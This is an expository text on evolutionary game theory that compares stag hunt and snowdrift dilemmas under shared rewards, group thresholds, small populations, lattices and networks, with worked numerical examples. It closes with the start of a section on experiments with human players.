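Consider a dilemma with T = 10, R = 8, P = 5 and S = 0. Greed is 2 and fear is 5, so ζ is 0.4. In pairs, a reward between 4 and 5 turns this dilemma into a stag hunt. In groups of three, 0.4 lies between 1/3 and 1/2, which puts the dilemma in the middle row. Full defection ends at a reward of 10 and full cooperation becomes an equilibrium at 12. At a reward of 12.24, where δ is 1.02, the gains are as follows:

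| Others who cooperate | Share of the reward | Loss in the dilemmas | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.24 | 10 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 6.12 | 7 | −0.88 |
| 2 | 4.08 | 4 | 0.08 |

The sign changes twice. If a share x of the population cooperates, the chances of meeting 0, 1 or 2 cooperators are (1 − x)², 2x(1 − x) and x². The average advantage is therefore

2.24(1 − x)² − 1.76x(1 − x) + 0.08x² = 2.24 − 6.24x + 4.08x²,

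which is zero at about 0.58 and 0.95. Cooperation spreads below 0.58, shrinks between the two values and spreads again above 0.95. The population has a stable mixture like a snowdrift game and, above it, a barrier like a stag hunt. If 90% cooperate at the start, the share falls to 58%, but if 97% do, it rises to 100%.

A larger reward lifts the whole curve, which moves the mixture up and the barrier down.

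| Reward ρ | Stable mixture | Barrier | Final share, from few cooperators | Final share, from nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | none | none | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 24% | none | 24% | 24% |
| 12.24 | 58% | 95% | 58% | 100% |
| 12.5 | 69% | 87% | 69% | 100% |
| 13 | none | none | 100% | 100% |

At a reward of about 12.58, or δ_c ≈ 1.049, the mixture and the barrier meet at 78% cooperators. At any higher reward, cooperating has the advantage at every share, so a population that had settled at 78% moves to full cooperation. If the sponsor then cuts the reward, everyone continues to cooperate until the reward drops below 12. The share of cooperators then falls to about 50%, whereas in a two-player stag hunt it would fall to zero.

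At a reward of 13, a player who knew that exactly one of the other two would cooperate would still gain 0.5 more by defecting. But players who meet at random do not know what the others will do, and cooperating gives them a higher average payoff whatever share of the population cooperates. Peña and Nöldeke do not count such a game as a cooperative dilemma, because full cooperation is both its only stable outcome and its best one.

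People who do know each other's roles can settle into an equilibrium where everyone gets less than if all cooperated. Cuesta and colleagues also work out the equilibria in which some members of a group always cooperate and the others never do. In this example, one cooperator and two defectors are in equilibrium at any reward from 10 to 14. At a reward of 13, the lone cooperator gets 13 and would get 10 by defecting. Each defector gets 15 and would get 14.5 by cooperating. If all three cooperated, each would get 20.33. In the two-player snowdrift game, a convention about roles prevents the outcome where neither driver shovels, but here it keeps two of the three people from cooperating when random meetings would have led everyone to cooperate.

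The two dilemmas from earlier sections behave differently in larger groups. The 5-3-1-0 dilemma has ζ = 2, so cooperation rises smoothly in groups of any size. The 5-4-3-0 dilemma has ζ = 1/3. In pairs, it has a stag hunt stage, where only full defection and full cooperation are stable. In groups of three, both thresholds fall at a reward of 6, so that stage disappears. At rewards between 6 and about 6.93, the three-player game instead has a mixture and a barrier.

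### Why the jump needs strong fear

The jump is easiest to understand in very large groups. If greed is 1 and fear is 4, then ζ is 1/4, and a cooperator loses an average of x + 4(1 − x) for each other group member, where x is the share of cooperators. Multiplying this loss by x gives the total compensation cooperators need, x(4 − 3x). On the same scale, the reward is δ.

The total compensation that cooperators need is 1 when everyone cooperates, but 4/3 when only two thirds do. There are fewer cooperators to compensate, but each loses more because they meet defectors. With δ = 1.2, the reward equals the total needed at x ≈ 0.46 and x ≈ 0.88. Between these values, the reward is too small and cooperation declines. The mixture at x ≈ 0.46 is therefore stable, while x ≈ 0.88 is a threshold above which cooperation grows.

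To bring a population from few cooperators to full cooperation, the sponsor has to offer the highest reward required along the way, which in this example is δ_c = 4/3. At that point the share of cooperators jumps from 2/3 to 1. The sponsor can then cut the reward by a quarter, to δ = 1, without losing any cooperators. For ζ below 1/2, the required reward peaks at x = 1/(2(1 − ζ)), and Cuesta and colleagues give the critical reward as δ_c = 1/(4ζ(1 − ζ)). If ζ is 1/2 or more, the required reward keeps rising until everyone cooperates, so there is no jump.

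The reward has to grow roughly with the square of the group's size to keep δ the same, because the number of pairs does. A lone cooperator who collects a reward of that size gains far more than they can lose to the n − 1 defectors. Full defection is therefore unstable in very large groups at any fixed δ above zero.

### A task that needs several people

Both games can also arise without a sponsor, from a task that succeeds only if enough people help. Peña and Nöldeke discuss a public good that is worth 1 to every member of a group if at least θ (theta) of them contribute. Each contributor gives up γ (gamma), an amount between 0 and 1, and doesn't get it back if fewer than θ people contribute.

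With two players and θ = 1, one contributor is enough. The payoffs are T = 1, R = S = 1 − γ and P = 0. A second contributor neither increases the benefit nor reduces what the first has to contribute, so R equals S and the game is a borderline snowdrift game. Andreas Diekmann described this game in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. With θ = 2, both players have to contribute, so R = 1 − γ, T = P = 0 and S = −γ. This is a stag hunt with its barrier at x = γ.

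In a group of any size, a player's contribution changes the outcome only if exactly θ − 1 others contribute. If fewer do, the good is not provided either way, and if more do, it is provided either way. The advantage of contributing is the chance that the contribution is needed minus its cost, which for three players with θ = 2 is 2x(1 − x) − γ.

| Contributors needed out of three, γ = 0.4 | Chance of being needed | Barrier | Stable mixture |
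|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 − x)² | none | 37% |
| 2 | 2x(1 − x) | 28% | 72% |
| 3 | x² | 63% | none |

When two of the three players have to contribute, the barrier lies below the mixture. If fewer than 28% contribute at the start, contributions die out. Otherwise the share settles at 72%. It never reaches 100%, because a third contribution adds no benefit. With the shared reward, the barrier lies above the mixture, so a population that has both always keeps some cooperators and may reach full cooperation.

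A contributor in this game is needed at most half the time, and this maximum occurs when x is 1/2. If the cost is more than 0.5, nobody contributes in the long run, even though two contributors could produce a total benefit of 3 for a total cost below 2.

In the volunteer's dilemma, larger groups are more likely to end up with no volunteer. At the stable mixture, the chance that none of the other n − 1 players volunteers must equal the cost of volunteering, γ. With a cost of 0.4, nobody volunteers in 16% of pairs, 25% of groups of three and 36% of groups of ten, and the share approaches 40% as groups grow further. Each person's average payoff is still 0.6 in groups of every size, because it must equal the payoff from always volunteering.

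A threshold is an extreme case of an S-shaped benefit, which grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Peña and Nöldeke show in the earlier version of their paper how the shape of the benefit determines the game when the cost is fixed and neither very high nor very low. The game is a snowdrift game if each extra contributor adds less than the one before, and a stag hunt if each adds more. An S-shaped benefit can produce both a barrier and a mixture in the same game.

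### Larger hunts and larger snowdrifts

Group versions of the stag hunt often include a threshold of this kind. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2009) starts with the example of lionesses hunting in Namibia's Etosha National Park. Two lionesses drive a herd from the sides towards one or two others waiting in the centre. This method needs at least three lionesses, and four do better.

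In one model, each contributor in a group of N players pays a cost c. If at least M players contribute, all N share F times the total contributed equally. Otherwise the contributors lose what they paid. For N = 3, M = 2 and c = 1, a player's gain from contributing is −1 if nobody else contributes, 2F/3 − 1 if one other player does and F/3 − 1 if both others do.

With F = 2.4, these gains are −1, 0.6 and −0.2. The barrier is at 1/2 and the stable mixture is at 5/6. Below F = 2.25, contributions always die out. Above F = 3, once the threshold is met, each extra contribution returns more to the contributor than they put in, so only the barrier remains and full cooperation is stable. The same pattern holds in larger groups, with F = N as the upper dividing line.

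Pacheco and colleagues call all of these games stag hunts, including "three in a boat, two must row", where a third rower does better by resting if the other two are rowing. Under Peña and Nöldeke's definition, a game is a stag hunt only when F is at least N. This definition is closer to the two-player stag hunt, in which neither player gains by defecting if the other cooperates.

The snowdrift game needs no threshold. Souza, Pacheco and Santos (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games*, imagine N drivers meeting at a blocked crossroads. Anyone who shovels shares the cost c equally with the other shovellers, and everyone gets home if at least one person shovels. The only stable outcome is a mixture. With b = 4 and c = 2, as before, their equation gives these results:

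| Drivers | Share who shovel | Average number of shovellers | Chance that nobody shovels | Average payoff | Payoff if all shovel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 1.33 | 11% | 2.67 | 3 |
| 3 | 44% | 1.33 | 17% | 2.75 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 13% | 1.28 | 25% | 2.84 | 3.80 |

The number of drivers who shovel hardly changes as the group grows, so each driver shovels less often. The road stays blocked more often, but the average payoff still rises a little because more people benefit when someone shovels. It rises much more slowly than the payoff they could all get by sharing the work.

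Souza and colleagues then require at least M shovellers. If fewer turn up, each of them wastes an effort of c/M. If there are two drivers and both are needed, they are in a stag hunt with its barrier at c/(2b), or 1/4 in this example. If two out of three are needed, the barrier is at 15% shovellers and the stable mixture has 90%, compared with 44% in the stable mixture when one person is enough. The harder task can leave the drivers better off because they can no longer count on a single volunteer. Once past the barrier, they clear the road 97% of the time instead of 83%, and their average payoff is 3.23 instead of 2.75.

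A high threshold can sustain cooperation even when the total cost exceeds the benefit to one person. If clearing the road costs 5 and all three drivers are needed, each driver's share of the cost is never more than 5/3, and the benefit to each is 4. One of Souza and colleagues' examples is an Amish church, which no member could build alone and which takes less work from each builder as more people help.

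Snowdrift and hawk-dove are the same game for two players, but they differ in larger groups. In *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games*, Chen, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2017) assume that doves share a resource only if no hawk is present. Otherwise the doves leave and the hawks fight over it, and injuries increase with the number of hawks. Larger groups bring more hawks into each fight, which makes fighting less attractive. With V = 2 and C = 6, doves make up 67% of the population when animals meet in pairs, the same share as shovellers in snowdrift. In groups of three, doves rise to 79% while shovellers fall to 44%.

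The difference arises because players produce a benefit in the snowdrift game but divide one in hawk-dove. In *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities*, Pires and Broom (2024) class snowdrift as a public goods dilemma and hawk-dove as a commons dilemma. An extra driver at the crossroads might do the shovelling, whereas an extra animal at the carcass is a possible opponent.

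A threshold also complicates the hawk-dove game. Chen and colleagues find that if enough doves can join forces to drive the hawks away, the population can have both a barrier and a stable mixture. As fights between hawks become more harmful, the barrier and the mixture can merge and disappear. Doves then take over, much as cooperators do when a shared reward passes its critical value.

### Too little cooperation, or too much

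Two players in a stag hunt or a snowdrift game may cooperate less than would be best for them, but never more. Peña and Nöldeke prove the same for groups of any size, if everyone is better off when all cooperate than when all defect, and if one more cooperator never harms any other member and sometimes helps.

The level of cooperation that gives the highest average payoff is never below a stable level. At a stable mixture, cooperators and defectors earn the same. If everyone cooperated less often, each player would on average have fewer cooperators around them, and so would earn no more than before, whichever action they took. The average payoff therefore cannot rise. A similar argument applies when full cooperation is stable.

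The contribution probability that gives the highest average payoff can be above the stable mixture, even where full cooperation would be wasteful. In the three-player task with θ = 2 and γ = 0.4, each person contributes with a probability of 72% at the stable mixture and earns 0.52 on average. They would each earn 0.60 if everyone contributed. The most they can earn on average when all use the same probability is 0.61, at 93%.

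The result depends on what counts as cooperation. In the earlier version, Peña and Nöldeke required only that an extra cooperator not reduce the other members' total payoff, so one member could lose if the rest gained at least as much. Under that broader definition, they found a three-player stag hunt with too much cooperation. If all three cooperate, each gets 1.1 and nobody gains by defecting. But if each cooperated with only 35% probability, they would average about 1.15. A second cooperator raises the first one's payoff from 0 to 1 and lowers the remaining defector's from 2 to 1.

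The published paper excludes such games by requiring that no individual be harmed. That is a reasonable meaning for "cooperation", but it makes the theorem partly a matter of definition. A shared reward can also violate the condition. Suppose two players have T = 7, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and cooperators share a reward of 9. Cooperating is then always the better choice, and two cooperators get 7.5 each, or 15 together. If only one cooperated, he would get 9 and the other 7, or 16 together. The sponsor pays 9 in either case. The second player's cooperation lowers the pair's total by 1, and he cooperates only to claim half of a reward that the first would otherwise have kept.

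## Small populations and neighbours

The replicator equation ignores chance and assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, but many real groups have only a few dozen members, who keep meeting the same people. In such groups, chance can push a stag hunt population past the threshold between all defecting and all cooperating, or eliminate one of the two strategies from a snowdrift population. A cooperator's success also depends on who its neighbours are.

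### Rare errors in the stag hunt

Under the replicator equation, a population of hare hunters never gets past the barrier at 3/4. In 1993 the economists Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob studied finite populations whose members usually play the best reply to what the others have just done, but occasionally make a mistake or experiment. Peyton Young studied similar models. Errors can push such a population out of either equilibrium, so it never stays in one permanently. Skyrms reports that when errors are rare, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare.

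Suppose 20 hunters each play the best reply to what the other 19 did in the last round, and each errs with a probability of 1/100. If everyone hunts deer, 5 errors in the same round are enough to switch the group to hare. If everyone hunts hare, 16 hunters have to err in the same round to switch the group to deer. Five or more errors coincide about once in 730,000 rounds, and sixteen or more about once in 2 × 10²⁸ rounds.

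Lower error rates make departures from both equilibria rarer, but they reduce the less likely departure by a larger factor. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not fall to zero as the error rate approaches zero. In a two-player stag hunt, the stochastically stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one, which has the larger basin of attraction and therefore takes more errors to leave.

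In the very long run, chance therefore removes the hysteresis described earlier for the 5-4-3-0 dilemma. Mutual cooperation becomes risk-dominant at a shared reward of 8/3. The population mostly defects below that value and mostly cooperates above it, whether the sponsor has been raising or lowering the reward.

However, the long run may be too long to matter. With 100 hunters and the same error rate, enough hunters err at once to end deer hunting about once in 10²⁷ rounds. In practice, a population that size would keep whichever habit it started with.

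Skyrms describes a 1993 model by the economist Glenn Ellison in which players are arranged in a circle and meet only those nearby. The population still ends up hunting hare most of the time, but it gets there much faster than it would without local interaction.

In the running example, hare is the best reply for a hunter with one neighbour of each kind. If two neighbouring deer hunters switch to hare by mistake in the same round, they therefore start a block of hare hunters that grows by one at each end every round. On a circle of 20 hunters, this happens about once in 500 rounds, and the block then covers the circle in nine more rounds. A block of deer hunters among hare hunters shrinks from both ends in the same way. The risk-dominant choice spreads because a hunter at the edge of a block has one neighbour of each kind.

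A different network can give deer hunting a better chance. Skyrms imagines a central Huntsman who meets everyone else in the group and revises his choice much less often than they do. If he switches to either animal by chance, the others probably all follow within two rounds. Since one such switch is enough to move the group either way, the group spends about half its time hunting deer.

### A single invader

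When people copy each other instead of working out a best reply, a single error can be enough to change what everyone does. Others may happen to copy a lone deer hunter, and the copying may spread until everyone hunts deer. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive the probability of this kind of takeover for several such processes. In one of them, a random member of the population compares payoffs with another and copies the other with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wd)), where d is how much more the other earns and w is the strength of selection. At w = 0 people copy at random, and at a high w they nearly always copy those who earn more and rarely copy those who earn less.

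If payoffs made no difference, a lone newcomer's strategy would take over a population of N with probability 1/N. In a stag hunt under weak selection, the probability is higher than 1/N if the barrier, the share of the population above which the newcomer's strategy earns more than the existing one, is less than a third. Traulsen and Hauert explain this one-third rule by noting that, over the course of an invasion, invaders meet other invaders a third of the time on average.

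Deer hunters invading a population of hare hunters average 4/3 when a third of their meetings are with other deer hunters, well below the 3 from a hare. Hare hunters invading a population of deer hunters get 3, while the deer hunters average 8/3 when a third of their meetings are with hare hunters, so the invaders have better odds than chance alone would give them. If a hare were worth between 4/3 and 8/3, neither strategy would be a good invader. In the 5-4-3-0 dilemma, the barrier falls to a third at a shared reward of 2.8. With a larger reward, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than by chance alone, although in an infinite population cooperation cannot spread from small numbers until the reward passes 3.

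The rule holds only when the product of N and w is small. When it is large, Traulsen and Hauert get the same result as the replicator equation, and a rare strategy at a disadvantage has almost no chance of taking over.

Their formulas also show how a population of imitators divides its time between the two equilibria. If newcomers of both kinds are very rare and equally frequent, the ratio of time spent hunting hare to time spent hunting deer equals the ratio of hare hunters' and deer hunters' chances of taking over. In the running stag hunt example, this ratio is e^(w(N + 1)). At w = 0.1, a group of 10 hunts hare 75% of the time, a group of 20 does so 89% of the time and a group of 50 more than 99%.

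### How long a snowdrift mixture lasts

In the snowdrift game, selection maintains a mixture of cooperators and defectors by favouring whichever type has become too rare. Chance will still eventually eliminate one type, but Traulsen and Hauert report that the average time this takes grows exponentially with population size and the strength of selection. The actual time varies widely around that average.

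In the running example of the snowdrift game with w = 1, the wait for the mixture to end in a large population becomes roughly ten times longer with every 14 additional drivers. When the mixture ends, the idlers are usually the ones who disappear, because a share of 2/3 shovellers is closer to 1 than to 0. The next idler to arrive then has a good chance of restoring the mixture.

All this assumes that players meet many partners before selection acts. In their 2009 review, Roca and colleagues also consider selection that acts after only a few games. In the extreme case, selection acts as soon as one pair has played. It then favours whichever strategy earns more when a cooperator meets a defector, which in both games is defection. Full defection replaces the snowdrift mixture, and in the stag hunt the basin of defection grows. The effect nearly disappears if most of an individual's reproductive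 success comes from sources other than the game.

### Three studies of drivers on a lattice

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players of a prisoner's dilemma on a square grid, where each player met only its eight neighbours. Cooperators survived in clusters, although they would have died out in a mixed population. Many researchers concluded that spatial structure generally helps cooperation. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008) discusses three later studies that applied the idea to the snowdrift game and got conflicting results.

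Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli (1996) studied the hawk-dove version of Snowdrift on a lattice. After each round, every player copied its neighbour with the highest payoff if that payoff was higher than its own. There were fewer hawks on the lattice than in a well-mixed population, so the lattice helped cooperation.

Hauert and Doebeli (2004) set R = 1, P = 0 and S = 2 − T, and varied T from 1 to 2. In a mixed population, this gives a share of 2 − T cooperators. Dividing the running snowdrift payoffs by 3 gives the case T = 4/3. Each player compared its payoff with a random neighbour's and, if the neighbour had earned more, copied it with a probability proportional to the difference. This "replicator rule" leads to the replicator equation in a large mixed population. On the lattice, it produced slightly more cooperation than in the mixed population when T was low, and less when T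 was medium or high.

Sysi-Aho and colleagues (2005) used the same payoffs, but each player chose the best reply to its neighbours' last moves instead of copying another player. Cooperation again rose for some values of T and fell for others, but the values were different. With eight neighbours, a driver in the running example should shovel if at most five of them do. This threshold is the same for every T between 1.25 and 1.375, so cooperation changes in steps as T rises, whereas in a mixed population it falls steadily.

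### The copying rule

Roca and colleagues trace the disagreement to these rules. They simulated 10,000 players on lattices with four, six or eight neighbours, and covered 1,681 games by varying S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2, with R fixed at 1 and P at 0. They ran every game 100 times, usually starting with half the players cooperating. They repeated the simulations on random networks where every player had the same number of neighbours, to separate the effect of the lattice from that of having few partners.

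If players copy their best neighbour, as in Killingback and Doebeli's study, an eight-neighbour lattice produces more cooperation than a mixed population along Hauert and Doebeli's line of snowdrift games until T reaches about 1.7. Under the replicator rule, the lattice produces more cooperation only until T reaches about 1.15. At T = 4/3, the lattice therefore has more shovellers than a mixed population if players copy their best neighbour, but fewer if they follow the replicator rule.

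Hauert and Doebeli argued that the snowdrift payoffs prevent cooperators from forming clusters. Roca and colleagues object that Nowak and May's prisoner's dilemmas border the snowdrift games, with no sudden change in payoffs between them. If both games use the same copying rule, the lattice affects them in much the same way near that border.

The table summarises their findings for an eight-neighbour lattice compared with a mixed population. The results for best replies come from the 2009 review.

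| Rule | Stag hunt | Snowdrift game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a random neighbour who earns more (replicator rule) | Much more cooperation | Somewhat less | Almost no change |
| Copy anyone nearby, or keep one's own strategy, in proportion to payoff (Moran rule) | Slightly more | Little change | Little change |
| Copy the best neighbour | Almost full cooperation | More, except where T is high | More in many games |
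| Play the best reply | More from a low start, less from a high one | Similar to a mixed population, but in steps | No change |

The stag hunt is the only one of the three games in which cooperation gains under every copying rule. An earlier survey by Hauert found that the effects of lattices hardly depended on the rule. Roca and colleagues argue that its simulations ran for far too short a time, because they lasted 48 steps and lattices of that size need well over 1,000 to settle.

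In *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, Hauert (2006) extended the comparison to groups whose members produce a shared benefit. He found that the size of the spatial effect depended on the rule. Local interaction helped cooperators in a narrow range of prisoner's dilemmas. When each extra contribution added less than the one before, as in a snowdrift game, local interaction sometimes helped cooperators but often harmed them.

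### Why clusters grow in one game and dissolve in the other

On a lattice, the share of cooperators among a player's neighbours can differ from the share in the population. Suppose a cluster of cooperators forms by chance and raises the local share above the mixed equilibrium x*. In a stag hunt, cooperation then has a higher payoff than defection, so nearby defectors switch to cooperating and the cluster grows. In a snowdrift game, defection has the higher payoff, so cooperators switch to defecting and the cluster breaks up.

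In one of Roca and colleagues' stag hunts, S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, so cooperation spreads through a well-mixed population only if more than 65% cooperate at the start. A well-mixed population that starts with 50% cooperators ends up with no cooperators. On an eight-neighbour lattice with the replicator rule, isolated cooperators die out at first, but denser patches of cooperators expand until everyone cooperates.

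This contrasts with Ellison's circle, where local interaction speeds up the collapse of deer hunting. Players in his model choose the best reply to what their neighbours do, whereas players in these simulations copy neighbours who do well. Suppose a block of three deer hunters is surrounded by hare hunters on a circle. The middle deer hunter earns 8 from two meetings, the two at the edges earn 4 each, and every hare hunter earns 6. A deer hunter at the edge would earn more by hunting hare, so a player who chooses the best reply switches, while one who copies the most successful neighbour follows the middle hunter and stays with deer.

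On the eight-neighbour lattice, copying the best neighbour can make deer hunting spread where it is not risk-dominant. Along a straight border between the two types, each deer hunter has five neighbours of their own kind and earns 5 × 4 = 20, while each hare hunter earns eight times the value of a hare. Deer hunting therefore spreads if a hare is worth less than 2.5, although it is risk-dominant only if a hare is worth less than 2. A two-by-three block of deer hunters is enough to start the spread, so the initial share of deer hunters hardly matters in a large population. With hares worth 3, as in the running example, the border does not move.

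In the running snowdrift game, shovellers at such a border earn 5 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 21 and idlers earn 3 × 4 = 12, so shovelling advances too, but it does not eliminate idling. A lone idler among shovellers earns 32, more than anyone else, so all eight neighbours copy him. The nine idlers then lower each other's payoffs, and after the next round of copying only the middle one still idles. If everyone updates at the same time, the patch keeps switching between one idler and nine.

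Patterns like this can depend on when players update. Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance showed in 1993 that cooperation in one of Nowak and May's games disappeared when players updated one at a time. Roca and colleagues find that timing rarely matters so much. The main exceptions are snowdrift games with a high T and a low S in which players copy their best neighbour.

### Triangles and hubs

The lattice has a strong effect only if a player's neighbours are often neighbours of each other. On a square lattice with four neighbours per player, they never are, and cooperation evolves much as it does on a random network. With six neighbours per player, 2/5 of the pairs of a player's neighbours are neighbours of each other, and with eight, 3/7 are. A defector who copies a cooperator then probably shares some cooperating neighbours with that cooperator, which helps the new cooperator succeed.

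Roca and colleagues also rewired 1% of the links at random, which created shortcuts across the lattice and left most of the triangles in place. The final levels of cooperation hardly changed, but the population reached them sooner.

Some networks have hubs, players with far more partners than most. The 2009 review describes work by Francisco Santos and colleagues, who found that hubs raise cooperation, especially in snowdrift games. When S is above P, a cooperator gains something from every partner, so a hub who cooperates earns a lot and its neighbours copy it. The hub then earns even more. A hub who defects also earns a lot at first, but earns less as its neighbours start to defect. The rise in cooperation is fairly robust to the copying rule in snowdrift games but not in stag hunts, where hubs reduce cooperation if players copy their highest-earning neighbour.

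### When payoffs matter only a little

When selection is weak, the effect of a network is simple enough to calculate. In *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) studied large networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, k, with k greater than 2. They found that cooperation evolves as it would in a mixed population with slightly different payoffs. The network adds an amount b to S and subtracts it from T. Their approximation works best for random networks, where short loops are rare.

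The size of b depends on how strategies spread. Under the imitation rule, a random player either keeps their strategy or adopts a neighbour's, with odds that depend on payoffs. In that case

b = [(k + 3)(R − P) − 3(T − S)] / [(k + 3)(k − 2)].

The term R − P helps cooperators, because players of the same type tend to be neighbours. The term T − S works against them, because a cooperator who meets a defector gives a competitor an advantage.

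With eight neighbours and a stag hunt where R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.5 and T = 0.5, b is (11 − 3)/66, or about 0.12. This raises S to −0.38 and reduces T to 0.38, so the barrier falls from 0.50 to 0.38. In a snowdrift game with the same R and P but S = 0.5 and T = 1.5, b is the same, and the share of cooperators in the stable mixture rises from 0.50 to 0.62.

Ohtsuki and Nowak consider two other rules. In death-birth updating, a random player dies and its neighbours compete to fill the place. In birth-death updating, a player reproduces with odds that depend on payoff, and the offspring replaces a random neighbour. Roca and colleagues swap the names "imitation" and "death-birth". The table gives the barriers and mixtures for eight neighbours.

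| Game | Mixed population | Birth-death | Imitation | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt with S = −0.5, T = 0.5: barrier | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Running stag hunt: barrier | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Snowdrift game with S = 0.5, T = 1.5: mixture | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Running snowdrift game: mixture | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Hauert explains that birth-death updating is worse for cooperators because a cooperator and a defector who compete under that rule are neighbours, so the cooperator has raised its rival's payoff. Under death-birth updating, rivals for an empty place are usually not neighbours.

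In the running stag hunt example, playing on a network helps deer hunters little under any of these rules, and birth-death updating hurts them. A lone deer hunter gets nothing while the hare hunter next to him gets 3, so he is at a large disadvantage when the two compete.

Cooperation can be lower under strong selection than the weak-selection formula predicts. In the snowdrift game with S = 0.5 and T = 1.5, the formula gives 62% cooperation under imitation, but Roca and colleagues' lattice simulations with the replicator rule gave less than 50%. The triangles in the lattice don't fully explain this result, because random networks also slightly reduce cooperation in snowdrift games under that rule.

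Roca and colleagues studied the strength of selection by using the same copying formula as Traulsen and Hauert and making players gradually less responsive to payoffs. At high responsiveness, the lattice strongly helped cooperation in stag hunts and reduced it in snowdrift games. As responsiveness fell, the lattice mattered less, and its effects on the two games became more alike. When players copy almost at random, a successful strategy spreads away from the place where it succeeded, so clusters are less likely to form.

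### Choosing partners

So far the players have been unable to choose whom they meet. Skyrms describes a model he developed with the mathematician Robin Pemantle, in which a small group of deer hunters and hare hunters at first meet at random. The more a hunter earns with someone, the more likely he becomes to choose that partner again.

The deer hunters learn to seek each other out, because meeting a hare hunter earns them nothing. The hare hunters also end up with each other, although they earn 3 whoever they meet, probably because the deer hunters stop visiting them.

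Once the two types have separated, deer hunters earn 4 each and hare hunters 3. If people occasionally copy whoever in the group is doing best, deer hunting gradually takes over, provided they change partners faster than they change strategies. If partners change too slowly, the group is more likely to end up hunting hare, as it would with random meetings. At intermediate speeds either outcome is possible, and the result depends heavily on early luck.

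The result also depends on how people revise their strategies. If they play the best reply to their last partner instead of copying the most successful person, those who have found a partner of the same kind have no reason to change. The group then stays divided into deer hunters and hare hunters who never meet.

In the snowdrift game, the two types would separate less willingly. Shovellers would also prefer to meet each other, but idlers would keep trying to meet shovellers, because an idler gets nothing from another idler.

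### When less attention pays

The strength of selection matters in most of these models, and researchers usually choose it. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, let it evolve instead. In their model, two players meet repeatedly. From time to time, one of them compares their payoff with what the other action would have earned and decides whether to switch. A player with low sensitivity to payoffs chooses almost at random, while one with high sensitivity nearly always picks the better action. Over a longer period, players whose sensitivity earns them higher payoffs leave more offspring.

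In most prisoner's dilemmas, sensitivity keeps increasing indefinitely because the more sensitive player defects more often and earns more. The main exceptions are dilemmas with very little greed, where a player who sometimes cooperates can lead the other to cooperate as well.

In many snowdrift games, sensitivity stops increasing at a finite level. Couto and colleagues give an example with T = 1.5, R = 1, S = 0.1 and P = 0. Suppose an inattentive player, with a sensitivity of 2, is shovelling while an attentive one, with a sensitivity of 16, idles. Stopping would lower the inattentive player's payoff by only 0.1, so it stops with a probability of 0.45 each time it can revise its choice. Once nobody is shovelling, the attentive player soon starts, because this raises its payoff by 0.1. The inattentive player is less likely to resume shovelling than it was to stop, because resuming would lower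 its payoff by 0.5. As a result, the inattentive player spends more time idling and earns more overall.

For snowdrift games with the usual ranking, this happens when greed is larger than S − P, the gain from shovelling alone, which puts the mixed equilibrium below 1/2. In the running snowdrift game, greed is 1 and the gain from shovelling alone is 2, so sensitivity keeps rising.

In stag hunts, the result depends on which choice is risk-dominant. If hunting deer is risk-dominant, more sensitive players hunt deer together more often, and sensitivity keeps rising. If hunting hare is risk-dominant, greater sensitivity can leave both players stuck hunting hare. In the stag hunt used as the running example, two players who choose at random both hunt deer in 25% of rounds. This falls to 11% at a sensitivity of 1 and 2% at a sensitivity of 2, because the players nearly always hunt hare.

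In some of these games the population splits into one group that chooses almost at random and another that reacts closely to what its partners do. Players in the first group sometimes hunt deer by chance, and a partner from the second then does best to join in. Couto and colleagues find that the split raises the population's average payoff, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the average falls as players become more sensitive. They also tested four other learning rules. The details changed, but under each rule sensitivity settled at a finite level in some games.

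## Experiments with people

In experiments, people make their own choices rather than following a rule set by the researcher, as players do in the models above. Experimenters show them a payoff table, convert their points into money or prizes, and usually run many rounds, often with a new partner each time. They tend to label the actions with numbers or colours so that players don't think about the stories behind the games.

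### The same people in four games

For *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (2016), Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues recruited 541 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 10 points (R), and mutual defection 5 (P). T varied from 5 to 15 and S from 0 to 10, which gave 121 payoff tables covering all four types of game. Each person played between 13 and 18 rounds, with a random partner and table every time. For every 40 points, they got one ticket in a draw for four 50-euro shopping vouchers.

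| Game | People who cooperated | Average of the theoretical equilibria | Expected from the five groups below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 29% | 0% | 23% |
| Snowdrift game | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| Stag hunt | 46% | 50% | 43% |
| Harmony game | 80% | 100% | 83% |

The theory is least accurate in the two games where it makes a definite prediction. More than a quarter of players cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, where the theory predicts that nobody will. In the harmony game it predicts that everybody will cooperate, but a fifth of players did not. The close match in the stag hunt is only weak evidence for the theory, because the predicted 50% is an average over equilibria that range from nobody cooperating to everybody cooperating.

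Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues then used an algorithm to sort the participants by how often each had cooperated in each type of game. The algorithm found five groups.

| Group | Share of people | When they cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | When S is at least as high as T |
| Pessimists | 21% | When S is above P (no fear) |
| Optimists | 20% | When T is below R (no greed) |
| Trustful | 17% | Almost always |
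| Undefined | 12% | About half the time, in any game |

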